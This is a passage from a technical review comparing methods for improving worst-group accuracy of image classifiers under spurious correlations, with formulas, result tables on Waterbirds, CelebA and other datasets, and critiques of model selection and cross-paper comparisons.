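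But balancing doesn't make the groups equally easy to learn. LaBonte, Hill and colleagues measured how much the network's features vary within each group along the direction of greatest variation. Even with the best class balancing, the features of a class's minority group varied more than those of its majority group, with one exception, in a run on CelebA. In nine of 12 runs across four datasets, the class where this difference was largest also had the largest accuracy gap between groups. The measured difference may be too large, because estimates of the greatest variation tend to be too high for groups with few images.

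### Matching distributions instead of numbers

Sampling the subgroups in equal numbers removes a shortcut only if the subgroups of different classes correspond to each other. Suppose LBC splits the waterbirds into "forest", "branch" and the images near the origin, most of which show water, and splits the landbirds into "pool", "beach" and the images near the origin, most of which show land. Equal sampling would then put about two thirds of the waterbirds on land and two thirds of the landbirds on water. The background would still predict the class, but land would now indicate a waterbird and water a landbird.

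What matters is that each background makes up the same proportion of every class. Class-conditional distribution balancing (CCDB), the method of Zhao and colleagues, aims for this directly and does not predict any groups. Let $z$ be the spurious features of an image and $y$ its class. CCDB tries to minimize

$$I(z,y) - H(y)$$

The first term, the mutual information, measures how much information the spurious features contain about the class. The second, the entropy of the class labels, is largest when all classes are equally common. Minimizing the difference therefore removes the spurious correlation and balances the classes.

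CCDB works in three stages. It first trains a network on part of the training data, about half, and adds a penalty that pulls images of the same class together. Zhao and colleagues found that training on less data makes the features reflect the shortcut more strongly. Next, CCDB fixes these features and learns a weight for every training image. The weights in each class add up to 1, which balances the classes automatically. They are chosen to bring the class's weighted mean $\mu_k$ and covariance $C_k$ close to the mean $\mu$ and covariance $C$ of the whole training set, by minimizing

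$$\lVert\mu_k-\mu\rVert^2 + \mathrm{tr}\left(C_k + C - 2\left(C^{1/2}C_kC^{1/2}\right)^{1/2}\right)$$

This is the squared 2-Wasserstein distance between two normal distributions, which is 0 when they have the same mean and covariance. An image, such as a waterbird on land, gets a high weight if it lies where its own class is rare and the other classes are common. In the third stage, CCDB trains a new classifier on images drawn according to their weights.

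Perfect matching would leave the groups unequal, with 74% of each class on land, because 74% of all Waterbirds training images have a land background. In practice, images in the minority groups received roughly ten times the weight of those in the majority groups. That ratio would put about 66% of the landbirds and 35% of the waterbirds on land, so the shortcut would be much weaker but still present.

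CCDB describes each class by a single mean and covariance, which is too simple if a class contains several distinct clusters. *Fine-Grained Class-Conditional Distribution Balancing for Debiased Learning* (Zhao and Zhang, 2026) presents a later version, FG-CCDB, that divides the data more finely. Unlike CCDB, it predicts groups. Zhao and Zhang train a series of deliberately biased classifiers and group the images by their true class and the class the last classifier predicts. They then calculate the weights from the group sizes, with no further optimization.

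Their formula for these weights appears to overcorrect. Let $q_i$ be the share of all training images for which the biased classifier predicts class $i$, $P_{ij}$ the corresponding share within true class $j$, and $M_{ij}$ the number of images in the group with predicted class $i$ and true class $j$. Each image gets the weight $q_i/(P_{ij}M_{ij})$, so the group's total weight is $q_i/P_{ij}$, but matching the distributions would require a total of $q_i$. If the groups were the true Waterbirds groups, the training draws would have these proportions.

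| Sampling rule | Landbird on land | Landbird on water | Waterbird on land | Waterbird on water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random draws | 73.0% | 3.8% | 1.2% | 22.0% |
| LBC's two rules | 27.2% | 27.2% | 22.8% | 22.8% |
| Exact distribution matching | 37.1% | 12.9% | 37.1% | 12.9% |
| FG-CCDB's published formula | 3.7% | 24.7% | 70.3% | 1.3% |

In the last row, 95% of the birds on land are waterbirds, which reverses the original shortcut. Zhao and Zhang describe their weighting as more aggressive than group balancing, with a ratio of 1,000 between the largest and smallest weights instead of 100. The published formula gives a ratio of about 1,180 here, whereas exact matching gives 62, the same as group balancing. The larger ratio therefore seems to come from the formula's additional division rather than from matching the distributions. The classifiers still performed well, so either the code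 differs from the formula or the training was too short for them to learn the reversed shortcut.

The table below gives worst-group accuracy on the first three datasets. The last column gives average accuracy on handwritten digits whose colour matched the class in 99.5% of the training images but not in the test set.

| Method | Group labels | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | Coloured digits |
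|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | none | 72.6% | 47.2% | 66.7% | 35.2% |
| GroupDRO | training and validation | 91.4% | 88.9% | 73.7% | 63.1% |
| CCDB | none | 90.5% | 85.3% | 75.0% | 83.2% |
| FG-CCDB | none | 90.6% | 89.2% | 78.5% | 89.0% |

Without using group labels, both methods come close to GroupDRO or exceed it. The GroupDRO figures for Waterbirds and CelebA are identical to those in Zheng and colleagues' earlier comparison, so they are unlikely to come from new experiments, and the comparison is probably not fully controlled. The finer version adds almost nothing on Waterbirds but about four points on CelebA.

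Zhao and Zhang also gave their predicted groups to other methods, which helps separate the effect of the groups from the effect of the weights. With these groups, GroupDRO reached 88.5% on Waterbirds and 85.2% on CelebA, and DFR reached 91.5% and 85.9%. FG-CCDB's weights did better than both on CelebA, but DFR did slightly better on Waterbirds. With the true groups, FG-CCDB reached 91.8% and 89.1%, so errors in the predicted groups lowered its accuracy only slightly. One of the Waterbirds figures must be wrong or calculated differently, because the reported average accuracy, 91.5%, is lower than the worst-group accuracy.

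Zhao and Zhang acknowledge that their group predictions are less reliable when the biased classifier's errors don't reflect the shortcut clearly. They give CelebA as an example, because it has only one small minority group. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.47 for that group, compared with 0.64 for the smallest group in Waterbirds. FG-CCDB's high worst-group accuracy on CelebA is therefore further evidence that balanced sampling can work well even when the predicted groups are inaccurate.

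## Choosing settings and a final model without group labels

LBC produces a new version of the classifier in every round, so users have to choose which version to keep, as well as settings such as the learning rate and the number of clusters. If the validation images had group labels, users could choose the version and settings with the highest worst-group accuracy on those images. In the main case LBC addresses, these labels are unavailable, so users need another selection criterion.

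### Why average validation accuracy misleads

Without group labels, the obvious substitute is average accuracy on the validation set, but this can favour a classifier that does much worse on a small group. CelebA's validation set has 19,867 images, including 16,811 of non-blond people but only 182 of blond men. Suppose one classifier is 40 points more accurate than another on blond men and one point less accurate on non-blond people. It gets about 73 more images of blond men right but 168 more images of non-blond people wrong, so its average accuracy is about half a point lower and it would be rejected.

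When Liu and colleagues tuned methods for average accuracy, they typically ended up with weaker regularization and longer training. Under those conditions, a network can memorize the exceptions to a shortcut while still relying on the shortcut.

Waterbirds is an easier case because its validation set splits each class evenly between the two backgrounds, so average accuracy should be a fair guide. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) supports this. Its method, POTER, reached 90.9% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds with group-labelled validation images, and 89.3% without the group labels, selecting the model by average validation accuracy. The paper suggests that selecting by average accuracy works when the validation set is representative of the test set.

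JTT nevertheless fell from 86.7% to 62.5% on Waterbirds when Liu and colleagues tuned it for average accuracy, possibly because of how they calculated the average. Their average test accuracy for ERM, 97.3%, is consistent with their accuracies for the four groups only if they weighted each group by its share of the training set, as Sagawa and colleagues did. If they weighted the validation average the same way, they tuned JTT for data in which the background still predicts the bird.

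### Pseudo-unbiased validation accuracy

LBC uses its detected attributes to make rare situations count for more. For each attribute $a$ in the list $\mathcal{A}$, it collects the validation images whose captions contain $a$ and measures the classifier's accuracy $M$ on them. The *pseudo-unbiased validation accuracy* is the plain average of these accuracies:

$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{a\in\mathcal{A}} M(\mathcal{D}^a_{\text{val}}; f_\theta)$$

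Here is an invented validation set of 180 bird images, each with one detected attribute, and how many each of two classifiers gets right.

| Attribute | Images | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|---|
| forest | 100 | 98 (98%) | 94 (94%) |
| water | 60 | 57 (95%) | 54 (90%) |
| pool | 10 | 5 (50%) | 8 (80%) |
| boat | 10 | 6 (60%) | 8 (80%) |
| Ordinary accuracy | 180 | 92.2% | 91.1% |
| Pseudo-unbiased accuracy | | 75.8% | 86.0% |

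A has higher ordinary accuracy, but B scores ten points higher on the new metric. The ranking reverses because the new metric weights each pool image ten times as heavily as each forest image. In real data, an image with four detected attributes belongs to four of the sets, and an image with none doesn't affect the metric.

However, the metric does not account for the class. Suppose 95 of the 100 forest images show landbirds and 5 show waterbirds. Classifier B could get 94 of the landbirds right and all 5 waterbirds wrong, and its accuracy on "forest" would still be 94%. The metric can reveal poor accuracy on a group only if some attribute's images come largely from that group.

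This is a serious limitation on CelebA. Suppose blond men made up the same small share of every attribute's images as they do of the whole validation set. A 40-point gain on them would then raise the metric by less than 0.4 points, and a half-point loss on non-blond people would cancel that increase.

### What group-labelled validation images are worth

The table below shows how far worst-group accuracy drops without group labels on the validation set. LBC's label-free results come from selection by the new metric. Liu and colleagues measured the results for JTT, Learning from Failure (LfF) and CVaR DRO, and tuned for average validation accuracy in the label-free case. LfF trains two networks side by side and gives more weight in the second to images that are hard for the first. CVaR DRO minimizes the average loss on the fraction of images with the highest loss.

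| Method | Waterbirds, with labels | Waterbirds, without | CelebA, with labels | CelebA, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LBC | 88.1% | 87.3% | 87.4% | 81.2% |
| JTT | 86.7% | 62.5% | 81.1% | 40.6% |
| LfF | 78.0% | 44.1% | 77.2% | 24.4% |
| CVaR DRO | 75.9% | 62.0% | 64.4% | 36.1% |

With group labels for the validation data, LBC comes within 3.3 points of GroupDRO on Waterbirds and 1.5 points on CelebA, although GroupDRO also uses group labels in training. Without those labels, LBC drops by 0.8 points on Waterbirds, which is within the variation between runs, and by 6.2 points on CelebA, which is well outside it (the standard deviations there are 1.8 and 1.5 points). If the labels affected only the choice of round, LBC's training on CelebA produced models about six points better than those the metric selected.

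Zheng and colleagues attribute LBC's small losses to the metric, but their comparison changes several things at once. JTT's learning rate, regularization, stopping time and repetition factor all depended on the validation set, while LBC's published settings were mostly the same for every dataset. LBC therefore had fewer settings that a poor selection criterion could affect. Isolating the metric's contribution would require selecting LBC's final version by ordinary accuracy and tuning JTT with the new metric.

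Even a method that uses full group labels in training has lower worst-group accuracy when the validation data lacks them. Idrissi and colleagues averaged worst-group accuracy over four datasets and found that GroupDRO lost 14.9 points when they selected models by average accuracy. Its accuracy fell to 65.6%, below the 73.5% that plain ERM reached with group-labelled validation data. The other methods lost between 10.4 and 24.4 points.

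A few labels can prevent much of this damage. On CelebA, Liu and colleagues tuned JTT with 993 labelled images, which would include about nine blond men, and reached 82.2%, slightly above the 81.1% from the full validation set. Nine images give a very rough estimate of accuracy, but that was enough to rule out the bad settings, which were some 40 points worse than the good ones.

It may not be enough when the candidates are closer together. *ShakyPrepend* (2026), which presents an algorithm for predicting well on many groups at once, compared selection rules on artificial data. In its small-sample experiments, with 260 training points per run, worst-group loss was so noisy that overall loss was often a more reliable criterion. Delzer and Bender likewise found only a fragile link between validation and test results on an image dataset called Follicles, even with true labels. When the labels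 came from an automatic method that clusters explanation heatmaps, the selection was little better than random. They suspect that the method had found a different spurious correlation. LBC's attributes could mislead in the same way.

### Whether small differences in the metric can rank models

Zheng and colleagues report the metric for all six versions of the spuriousness score. On Waterbirds it ranges from 94.3% to 95.1%, and versions with higher values mostly have higher worst-group test accuracy (the correlation is 0.88, calculated from the published averages). On CelebA the metric ranges only from 94.3% to 94.6%, while worst-group accuracy ranges from 78.1% to 81.2%, and the correlation is 0.24. The version with the second-highest metric value has the lowest worst-group accuracy, and the correlation is negative if the standard score is excluded.

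Differences of 0.3 points on CelebA are too small to trust. A word that occurs ten times in the 162,770 training captions would occur about once in the validation captions. With 345 attributes, an image that is alone in its set moves the metric by 0.29 points, nearly the whole gap between the best and worst of the six versions. The published values are averages over five runs, which reduces the noise from training but not the noise from rare words, because every run uses the same validation images.

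The metric picked the best version on both datasets. On CelebA, that version had the lowest average test accuracy of the six, so ordinary validation accuracy might well have ranked it last. This is some evidence that the metric contains information that average accuracy lacks. But choosing correctly once among six versions could easily be luck, and LBC uses the metric to choose between rounds of the same run. Plotting the metric against worst-group accuracy over the 50 rounds would test that use more directly.

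### Measuring each class separately

A simpler criterion takes the class into account and needs no captions. In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained more than 10,000 models with 20 methods on 12 datasets. For six of the datasets, they report how much worst-group test accuracy each rule for stopping training loses compared with an oracle that stops at the best point.

| Stopping rule | CelebA | MetaShift | Average of six datasets |
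|---|---|---|---|
| Highest worst-class accuracy | −5.0 | −1.5 | −1.8 |
| Highest average of the class accuracies | −4.4 | −1.7 | −2.7 |
| Highest overall accuracy | −18.6 | −1.9 | −15.0 |

On CelebA, the class with the lowest accuracy is usually blond people, and blond men make up 6% of that class in the validation set. A 40-point gain on blond men therefore raises the class's accuracy by 2.4 points, more than six times the effect on overall accuracy. The rule works because the worst group belongs to the class that the classifier handles worse. On MetaShift, which contains cats and dogs, the choice of rule hardly matters. The CelebA losses vary widely between models, with standard deviations of 6.3 points for worst-class accuracy and 12.0 for overall accuracy.

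*Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (2025) uses worst-class accuracy whenever group labels are missing. Worst-class accuracy would also be an informative baseline for LBC's metric, since a criterion based on captions should at least beat one that needs only class labels.

Tsirigotis, Monteiro and colleagues (2023), in *Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information*, go further and estimate the groups. They argue that methods described as unsupervised still depend on group information, because these methods use labelled validation images to choose a model and assume that every group occurs in training. Their method, uLA, first pretrains a network on the images without labels (for Waterbirds, it uses a network pretrained on ImageNet instead), then trains a linear classifier on the network's fixed features to predict the class. Such a simple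 classifier tends to rely on the shortcut, so its prediction $b$ can stand in for the missing attribute. uLA then trains the final network with a correction for how often each class occurs with each value of $b$, and drops the correction after training.

The same predictions provide the validation criterion. With $C$ classes, uLA sorts the validation images into $C^2$ sets $S_{y,b}$ by true class $y$ and biased prediction $b$, and calculates

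$$\frac{1}{C^2}\sum_{y,b}\frac{1}{|S_{y,b}|}\sum_{i\in S_{y,b}}\mathbb{1}[\hat{y}(x_i)=y_i]$$

where the last term is 1 if the final network classifies image $i$ correctly and 0 otherwise. On tasks with few classes, Tsirigotis and colleagues use the lowest accuracy of any set instead of the average.

This can work better than averaging over attributes. For example, if the biased classifier missed half the blond men in CelebA's validation set and a tenth of the blond women, it would call 91 blond men and 287 blond women non-blond. Blond men would make up 24% of these images, compared with 0.9% of all validation images, so an improvement on them would be much easier to see. The misclassified images also include some that are hard for other reasons, such as poor lighting or a wrong label, and a network scores better on this criterion for getting those right too.

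The biased classifier must not be too accurate. If it classified every validation image correctly, the sets that hold its mistakes would be empty and the criterion would reduce to accuracy within the classes. Tsirigotis and colleagues tested this on a version of CIFAR-10 in which a type of image corruption matches the class in 99% of the training images. Their criterion correlated with group-balanced test accuracy at 0.82 when the biased classifier used features learned without labels, and at 0.69 when the biased classifier came from ordinary supervised training. The 95% confidence intervals for the two correlations overlap slightly.

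Without group labels in training or validation, uLA reached worst-group accuracies of 86.1% on Waterbirds and 86.5% on CelebA, with standard deviations of 1.5 and 3.7 points. The CelebA result is close to what LBC achieves with labelled validation images. uLA's pretraining and loss also differ from LBC's, so the result doesn't show that its selection criterion alone is better.

LBC could apply the same idea without a second network by averaging accuracy over pairs of class and attribute. For example, "blond" with "man" would count separately from "non-blond" with "man". This would make the sets even smaller, so rare pairs would need a minimum size.

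No criterion can measure performance on a group that is absent from the validation set. Tsirigotis and colleagues tested this case with photographs of coloured objects on a robotic arm. The task is to name the shape, and each shape appears in only some of the colours during training and validation. With half the shape-colour combinations missing, ERM, JTT and GroupDRO all scored between 46% and 49% on a test set with every combination. uLA scored 80.5%, which the researchers attribute to the pretraining.

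### The number of clusters and other settings

Zheng and colleagues trained LBC with a learning rate of 0.0001 and batches of 128 images on every dataset. The other settings varied slightly.

| Dataset | Clusters $K$ | Rounds | Batches per round | Criterion for the final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, CelebA | 3 | 50 | 20 | pseudo-unbiased accuracy |
| NICO | 3 | 50 | 50 | pseudo-unbiased accuracy |
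| ImageNet-9 | 4 | 100 | 200 | ordinary validation accuracy |

LBC's results on ImageNet-9 are therefore no evidence for the new metric. Its results on NICO are weak evidence, because the NICO validation set contains the same number of images of each animal in every setting, including three settings per animal that never occur in training. As with Waterbirds, the people who built the validation set used knowledge of the spurious attribute to balance it.

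On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was lower with $K = 2$ and with $K$ above 10. Zheng and colleagues say that two clusters limit the variety of behaviour LBC can find. This seems plausible even though each class has only two true groups, because LBC clusters both classes together and may need separate clusters for landbirds near water, waterbirds on land, and images near the origin. Very large values probably do worse because they create tiny subgroups. With ten clusters and two classes, a batch has only about six images per subgroup, and LBC would repeat the few images in the smallest subgroups very often.

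The test of $K$ measures worst-group accuracy, which requires group labels, and Zheng and colleagues don't state whether they used validation or test images. If they chose $K = 3$ because of this test, some group information entered a method they present as free of it. The leak would be small, since $K$ is a single number and they kept the same value for CelebA and NICO. uLA may have a similar leak. Tsirigotis and colleagues report that the lowest-accuracy version of their criterion was more suitable when there are few classes, and they probably needed group-labelled results to find that out.

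Other comparisons use group labels openly. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) selects the best version of every method by worst-group accuracy, even for methods designed to work without group labels. This gives every method the same advantage, so the comparison of training methods is fair, but it overstates how well the label-free methods would perform in practice. Kumar's blur test can be used to choose when to stop training without any labelled images, which avoids one common source of this problem.

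For a new dataset, one could choose $K$ by silhouette analysis, as SPARE does, or by the same criterion used to select the final model. Either way, one has to choose $K$ before anyone looks at group-labelled results.

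## How far worst-group accuracy improves

In the main test of LBC, Zheng and colleagues compared it with ERM and six other methods on Waterbirds and CelebA, without group labels for training or model selection. The table shows the results for ERM, LBC and LBC's two strongest competitors. It also includes GroupDRO, which had full group labels, as a reference.

| Method | Group labels | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, average |
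|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | none | 66.4% | 90.2% | 45.7% | 95.5% |
| DivDis | none | 81.0% | 90.7% | 55.0% | 90.8% |
| MaskTune | none | 86.4% | 93.0% | 78.0% | 91.3% |
| LBC | none | 87.3% | 93.2% | 81.2% | 92.2% |
| GroupDRO | training and validation | 91.4% | 93.5% | 88.9% | 92.9% |

LBC's worst-group accuracy is 20.9 points higher than ERM's on Waterbirds and 35.5 points higher on CelebA. These gains close a little over 80% of the gap between ERM and GroupDRO on each dataset.

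LBC's lead over MaskTune, the strongest of the other label-free methods, is much smaller. MaskTune hides the parts of each image that a trained network relied on most, then trains the network further. It needs no captions, scores or clusters, yet it trails LBC by only 0.9 points on Waterbirds and 3.2 on CelebA. Without group labels, JTT, LfF and CVaR DRO all did worse than ERM, so LBC's lead over them is weak evidence that it works well.

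On Waterbirds, LBC's average accuracy is also higher than ERM's, but this probably reflects how Zheng and colleagues calculated the average. Half the test birds appear on the less common background for their class, so classifying them more accurately raises the average considerably if every image counts equally. Sagawa and colleagues instead weighted the groups by their shares of the training data. With those weights, ERM's average would be 90.2% only if it were right on at most about 91% of the birds on matching backgrounds, and Kumar's ERM network was right on 98% of them. GroupDRO's average in the table was published by Sagawa and colleagues using training weights, so it isn't directly comparable with LBC's.

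The drawback is clearer on CelebA, where the test set has nearly the same mix of groups as the training set. Average accuracy falls by 3.3 points. If blond men are the worst group for both classifiers, LBC classifies about 64 more of the 180 blond men correctly than ERM does, but about 660 fewer images correctly overall. Zheng and colleagues attribute the lower average to less consistent predictions for non-blond people, who make up 87% of the test images.

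### How precise the figures are

An accuracy of 81.2% on 180 test images has a standard error of 2.9 points from the choice of images, which gives a 95% interval from about 75% to 87%. Averaging over five training runs doesn't narrow this interval, because every run uses the same 180 images. The published standard deviation of 1.5 points covers only the variation between runs.

LBC's gain over ERM on CelebA is far too large to be chance. Its 3.2-point lead over MaskTune is harder to judge because it amounts to about six photographs. Two classifiers tested on the same images will share some of their errors, so a comparison between them is more precise than their separate intervals suggest. Calculating how much more precise would require their predictions for each image.

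LBC's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds is 0.9 points higher than MaskTune's, but this difference is too small to show that LBC is better. The standard deviation between runs is 1.8 points for LBC and 1.9 for MaskTune. The smaller test groups also have only 642 images each, which gives a standard error of 1.3 points at an accuracy of 87.3%.

### Texture, difficult photographs and unfamiliar settings

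Zheng and colleagues also tested LBC on three datasets for which they report only average accuracies. The table compares LBC with ERM and with the best other method that used no spurious-attribute labels.

| Test | ERM | Best other method | LBC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-9, validation images | 90.8% | 95.7% | 97.0% |
| ImageNet-9, averaged over texture groups | 88.8% | 95.2% | 96.0% |
| ImageNet-A | 24.9% | 36.0% | 40.6% |
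| NICO, test images | 42.6% | 52.8% | 65.3% |

The ImageNet-9 test measures whether a classifier relies on texture, such as fur or scales, instead of an animal's overall form. Earlier researchers clustered the validation images by texture. The "unbiased" accuracy is the average of the accuracies on these clusters, so a common texture doesn't dominate the result.

ImageNet-A is a harder test of the same classifier. Its 1,087 photographs from the same nine classes can be difficult for many reasons, including unusual poses and small or hidden animals. A higher score shows that the classifier is more accurate on difficult images, but the classifier may still rely on a particular shortcut.

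NICO tests reliance on an animal's surroundings or activity. Each of its ten animals appears in seven settings during training, such as a dog on grass or in a cage, and the number of images falls steeply from the most common setting to the rarest. The test set contains equal numbers of images from those seven settings and three new ones, which for dogs are at home, in the street and on snow. LBC's gain over ERM is largest on NICO, at 22.7 points, although its standard deviation is 2.5 points.

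None of these figures is a worst-group accuracy, and an average that counts every group equally can be high even when accuracy on one group is low. Kumar's ERM network on Waterbirds averages 82% over the four groups but recognizes only 57.3% of waterbirds on land. LBC's average of 96.0% over texture groups could likewise include a group with much lower accuracy.

Pretraining may also account for part of the gain on ImageNet-9, because LBC's network had already trained on ImageNet, the source of ImageNet-9. When Zheng and colleagues started from an ERM network without this pretraining, LBC's unbiased accuracy was 92.1%, below three of the methods in their comparison. They don't specify whether those methods used pretraining. If ERM's 88.8% came from a network trained from scratch, LBC's gain under equal conditions would be 3.3 points instead of 7.2. Pretraining mattered much less on ImageNet-A.

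### Later methods that drop the text attributes

Two later methods from the team that designed LBC, both from 2025, look for shortcuts in the network's internal features instead of in captions, and they retrain only the network's last layer. They can in principle detect a pattern that no caption would include, but they don't produce a list of words that a person can check.

Zheng, Ye and Zhang (2025), in *ShortcutProbe*, start from images of different classes that the network assigns to the same class. If a landbird and a waterbird are both classified as "waterbird", their features may share something that causes this prediction without defining the class. The method learns a small set of directions, the columns of a matrix $A$, and projects each image's feature vector $v$ onto the space they span:

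$$s = A(A^{T}A)^{-1}A^{T}v$$

It chooses $A$ so that the existing output layer still makes the same prediction from $s$ alone, and so that $s$ stays close to $v$. The projection then serves as an estimate of the shortcut. In the next step, ShortcutProbe retrains the output layer by minimizing

$$\lambda\,\frac{\mathcal{L}_{\text{ori}}}{\mathcal{L}_{\text{spu}}}$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{ori}}$ is the classification loss on the full features and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{spu}}$ the loss on the projections. The ratio is small when the layer classifies images correctly but can't do so from the shortcut alone. The paper describes $\lambda$ as controlling the strength of the penalty on shortcuts. In the published formula, however, it multiplies the whole ratio, so it changes the size of the training steps rather than the balance between the two losses.

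On Waterbirds, one learned direction matched images with land backgrounds and the other matched images with water backgrounds. On CelebA, the two directions matched men and women. In a test on chest X-rays, retraining still helped when the directions were random, which suggests that finding the right directions only partly explains the improvement. Removing the shortcut loss altogether, however, gave the worst result.

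*NeuronTune* examines each feature separately. For feature $i$ and class $y$, it compares the median activation on misclassified images of the class with the median on correctly classified ones:

$$\delta_i^y = \mathrm{median}(\text{misclassified}) - \mathrm{median}(\text{correct})$$

A positive difference means the feature tends to be more active when the network misclassifies images from that class. If waterbirds on land activate a feature strongly and the network misclassifies them, the feature probably represents land. NeuronTune sets every feature with a positive difference for any class to zero, retrains the last layer on class-balanced batches, and repeats. It selects a final model by the sum of the absolute differences, without group labels.

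Without setting the features to zero, the same retraining reached 82.7% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and 53.9% on CelebA, compared with 92.2% and 83.1% for the full method. In a version tuned on validation images, multiplying the features by 0.2 gave 71.5% on CelebA, while removing them gave 87.3%, probably because a linear layer can undo the weakening by giving the features larger weights.

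LBC computes its scores on training images, which the network may have memorized, and results from NeuronTune suggest that this is a weakness. When NeuronTune looked for biased features in the training images instead of the validation images, its worst-group accuracy fell to 78.0% on Waterbirds and 58.5% on CelebA. The Waterbirds validation set is more balanced than the training set, which could explain part of the drop. CelebA's validation set has the same imbalance as its training set, so memorization is the more likely cause there. LBC might therefore also gain from computing its scores on held-out images.

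The published results for the three methods are as follows.

| Measure | LBC | ShortcutProbe | NeuronTune |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, worst group | 87.3% | 90.8% | 92.2% |
| CelebA, worst group | 81.2% | 83.4% | 83.1% |
| ImageNet-9, validation | 97.0% | 96.9% | 93.7% |
| ImageNet-A | 40.6% | 45.3% | 37.3% |
| Use of validation images on Waterbirds and CelebA | choosing a model | retraining and choosing a model | finding biased features and choosing a model |

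ShortcutProbe also reached 90.5% on NICO, but this isn't comparable with LBC's 65.3%. Its version of the dataset has 10,298 training images instead of 2,840, and ERM alone reaches 75.9% on it.

ShortcutProbe has had at least one independent test. In *Peel, Don't Whack*, Alavi (2026) compared it with other methods using the same type of network, the same optimizer, three seeds and the final model from each run. The comparison included Waterbirds, CelebA, UrbanCars (where both the background and a nearby object are spurious) and Spawrious (where the class correlates with the location). These are the worst-group accuracies.

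| Dataset | ERM | ShortcutProbe | GroupDRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.1% | 85.6% | 86.3% |
| CelebA | 44.8% | 82.4% | 87.6% |
| UrbanCars | 20.0% | 88.5% | 80.5% |
| Spawrious, one-to-one | 55.1% | 55.1% | 80.1% |
| Spawrious, many-to-many | 34.1% | 32.7% | 40.2% |

Alavi's Waterbirds result for ShortcutProbe is 5.2 points below the published one, but the ERM result is also 6.2 points lower. ShortcutProbe's gain over ERM is therefore almost the same, 11.5 points in Alavi's experiments and 10.5 in the original paper. On CelebA, the gains are 37.6 and 37.8 points. These similar gains are good evidence that the improvement on the two standard benchmarks is real.

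ShortcutProbe did not help on Spawrious, possibly because it learns from the network's mistakes on validation images. If these images contain the same correlation as the training set, the network may make too few informative mistakes. LBC scores attributes by the classifier's mistakes on training images, so it could have the same difficulty.

None of the independent papers cited above reruns LBC, so its results come only from experiments by the team that designed it. ShortcutProbe doesn't compare against LBC either, although the same three researchers wrote both papers.

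### Why results from different papers cannot be ranked

Results for identical methods differ greatly between papers, so these tables don't establish that NeuronTune beats ShortcutProbe on Waterbirds, or that both beat LBC. *Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features* (Joshi, Xue and colleagues, 2023) adds further measurements from a benchmark of more than 5,000 trained models. The table shows worst-group accuracies for ERM and for DFR, which retrains the last layer.

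| Source | ERM, Waterbirds | ERM, CelebA | DFR, Waterbirds | DFR, CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar | 57.3% | – | – | – |
| Zheng and colleagues, LBC | 66.4% | 45.7% | 80.2% | 69.4% |
| *NeuronTune* | 72.6% | 47.2% | 92.4% | 87.0% |
| Alavi | 74.1% | 44.8% | 92.2% | 89.9% |
| Joshi and colleagues | 80.1% | 78.7% | 90.6% | 89.1% |
| Zheng and colleagues, ShortcutProbe | 80.3% | 45.6% | 90.3% | 72.2% |

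ERM's reported worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds varies by 23 points, which is more than LBC's entire gain on that dataset. LBC's 87.3% would be an improvement of only 7 points over the ERM result in the ShortcutProbe paper. The appendices of the LBC and ShortcutProbe papers list the same ERM settings for Waterbirds, including the learning rate, batch size and number of epochs. The LBC paper gives no standard deviation for its ERM result, so the figure may come from earlier work rather than from the network that LBC started with.

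Model selection explains the largest difference on CelebA. Joshi and colleagues tried 16 combinations of settings for each method and chose the one with the highest worst-group accuracy on labelled validation images. Their ERM classifier reached 78.7% on the worst group, but its average accuracy was 83.4%, about 12 points lower than in most other papers.

Versions of DFR differ mainly in the images and labels used to retrain the last layer. Alavi, *NeuronTune*, and Joshi and colleagues report about 91% to 92% on Waterbirds when the layer is retrained with group labels. In the ShortcutProbe paper, DFR had only class labels, which made little difference on Waterbirds, where the validation set is balanced within each class, but a large difference on CelebA. The 80.2% in the LBC paper is about 12 points below the usual result, even though that version had validation group labels. Zheng and colleagues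 don't describe how they ran it, and they may have used the labels only to choose a model. Because their DFR result is so low, LBC's lead over it is not evidence that LBC beats DFR at its best.

The two methods also retrain on different images. On Waterbirds, ShortcutProbe retrains the last layer on only about 180 validation images, the ones for which the network's predictions are most confident. But it picks them from a set that the network has not trained on and in which half the images are exceptions to the shortcut. LBC uses training images, of which 5% are exceptions. This could account for a difference of a few points.

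Results for GroupDRO, the reference method, also vary between experiments. It reaches 91.4% on Waterbirds in Sagawa and colleagues' experiments, 86.3% in Alavi's and 85.7% in Joshi and colleagues'. LBC scores below the first figure and above the other two. It is reasonable to say that LBC comes close to GroupDRO, but the exact gap is unknown.

A fair ranking would require one team to run all the methods from the same initial network, with the same images available for retraining and the same rule for choosing a model. Alavi's results suggest that gains over ERM are somewhat more informative than absolute accuracies, but comparing gains is still not fair, because a weak baseline leaves more room for improvement.

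### More groups, more classes and slower shortcuts

Waterbirds and CelebA have two classes, one known spurious attribute and four groups. Joshi and colleagues tested harder cases. They compared ERM and eight other methods on five datasets, two of them new, and tuned every method with group-labelled validation images. They did not test LBC. These are the worst-group accuracies of ERM and some of the other methods.

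| | Waterbirds | CelebA | UrbanCars | SpuCoAnimals | SpuCoSun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classes / groups | 2 / 4 | 2 / 4 | 2 / 8 | 4 / 8 | 4 / 16 |
| ERM | 80.1% | 78.7% | 56.8% | 39.0% | 29.3% |
| JTT | 83.1% | 81.5% | 68.3% | 57.4% | 55.8% |
| EIIL | 83.5% | 78.9% | 78.9% | 64.9% | 65.9% |
| SPARE | 91.6% | 86.5% | 80.5% | 61.6% | 62.2% |
| Equal sampling of true groups | 88.1% | 88.6% | 82.7% | 69.9% | 69.9% |

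In SpuCoAnimals, landbirds and waterbirds usually appear on matching backgrounds, while small dogs usually appear indoors and big dogs outdoors. The classes in SpuCoSun are four types of scene, and an image generator added an object to each image. In each class, 98.5% of the training images contain the usual kind of object for that class, such as sports equipment in recreational scenes and fruit or vegetables in residential scenes.

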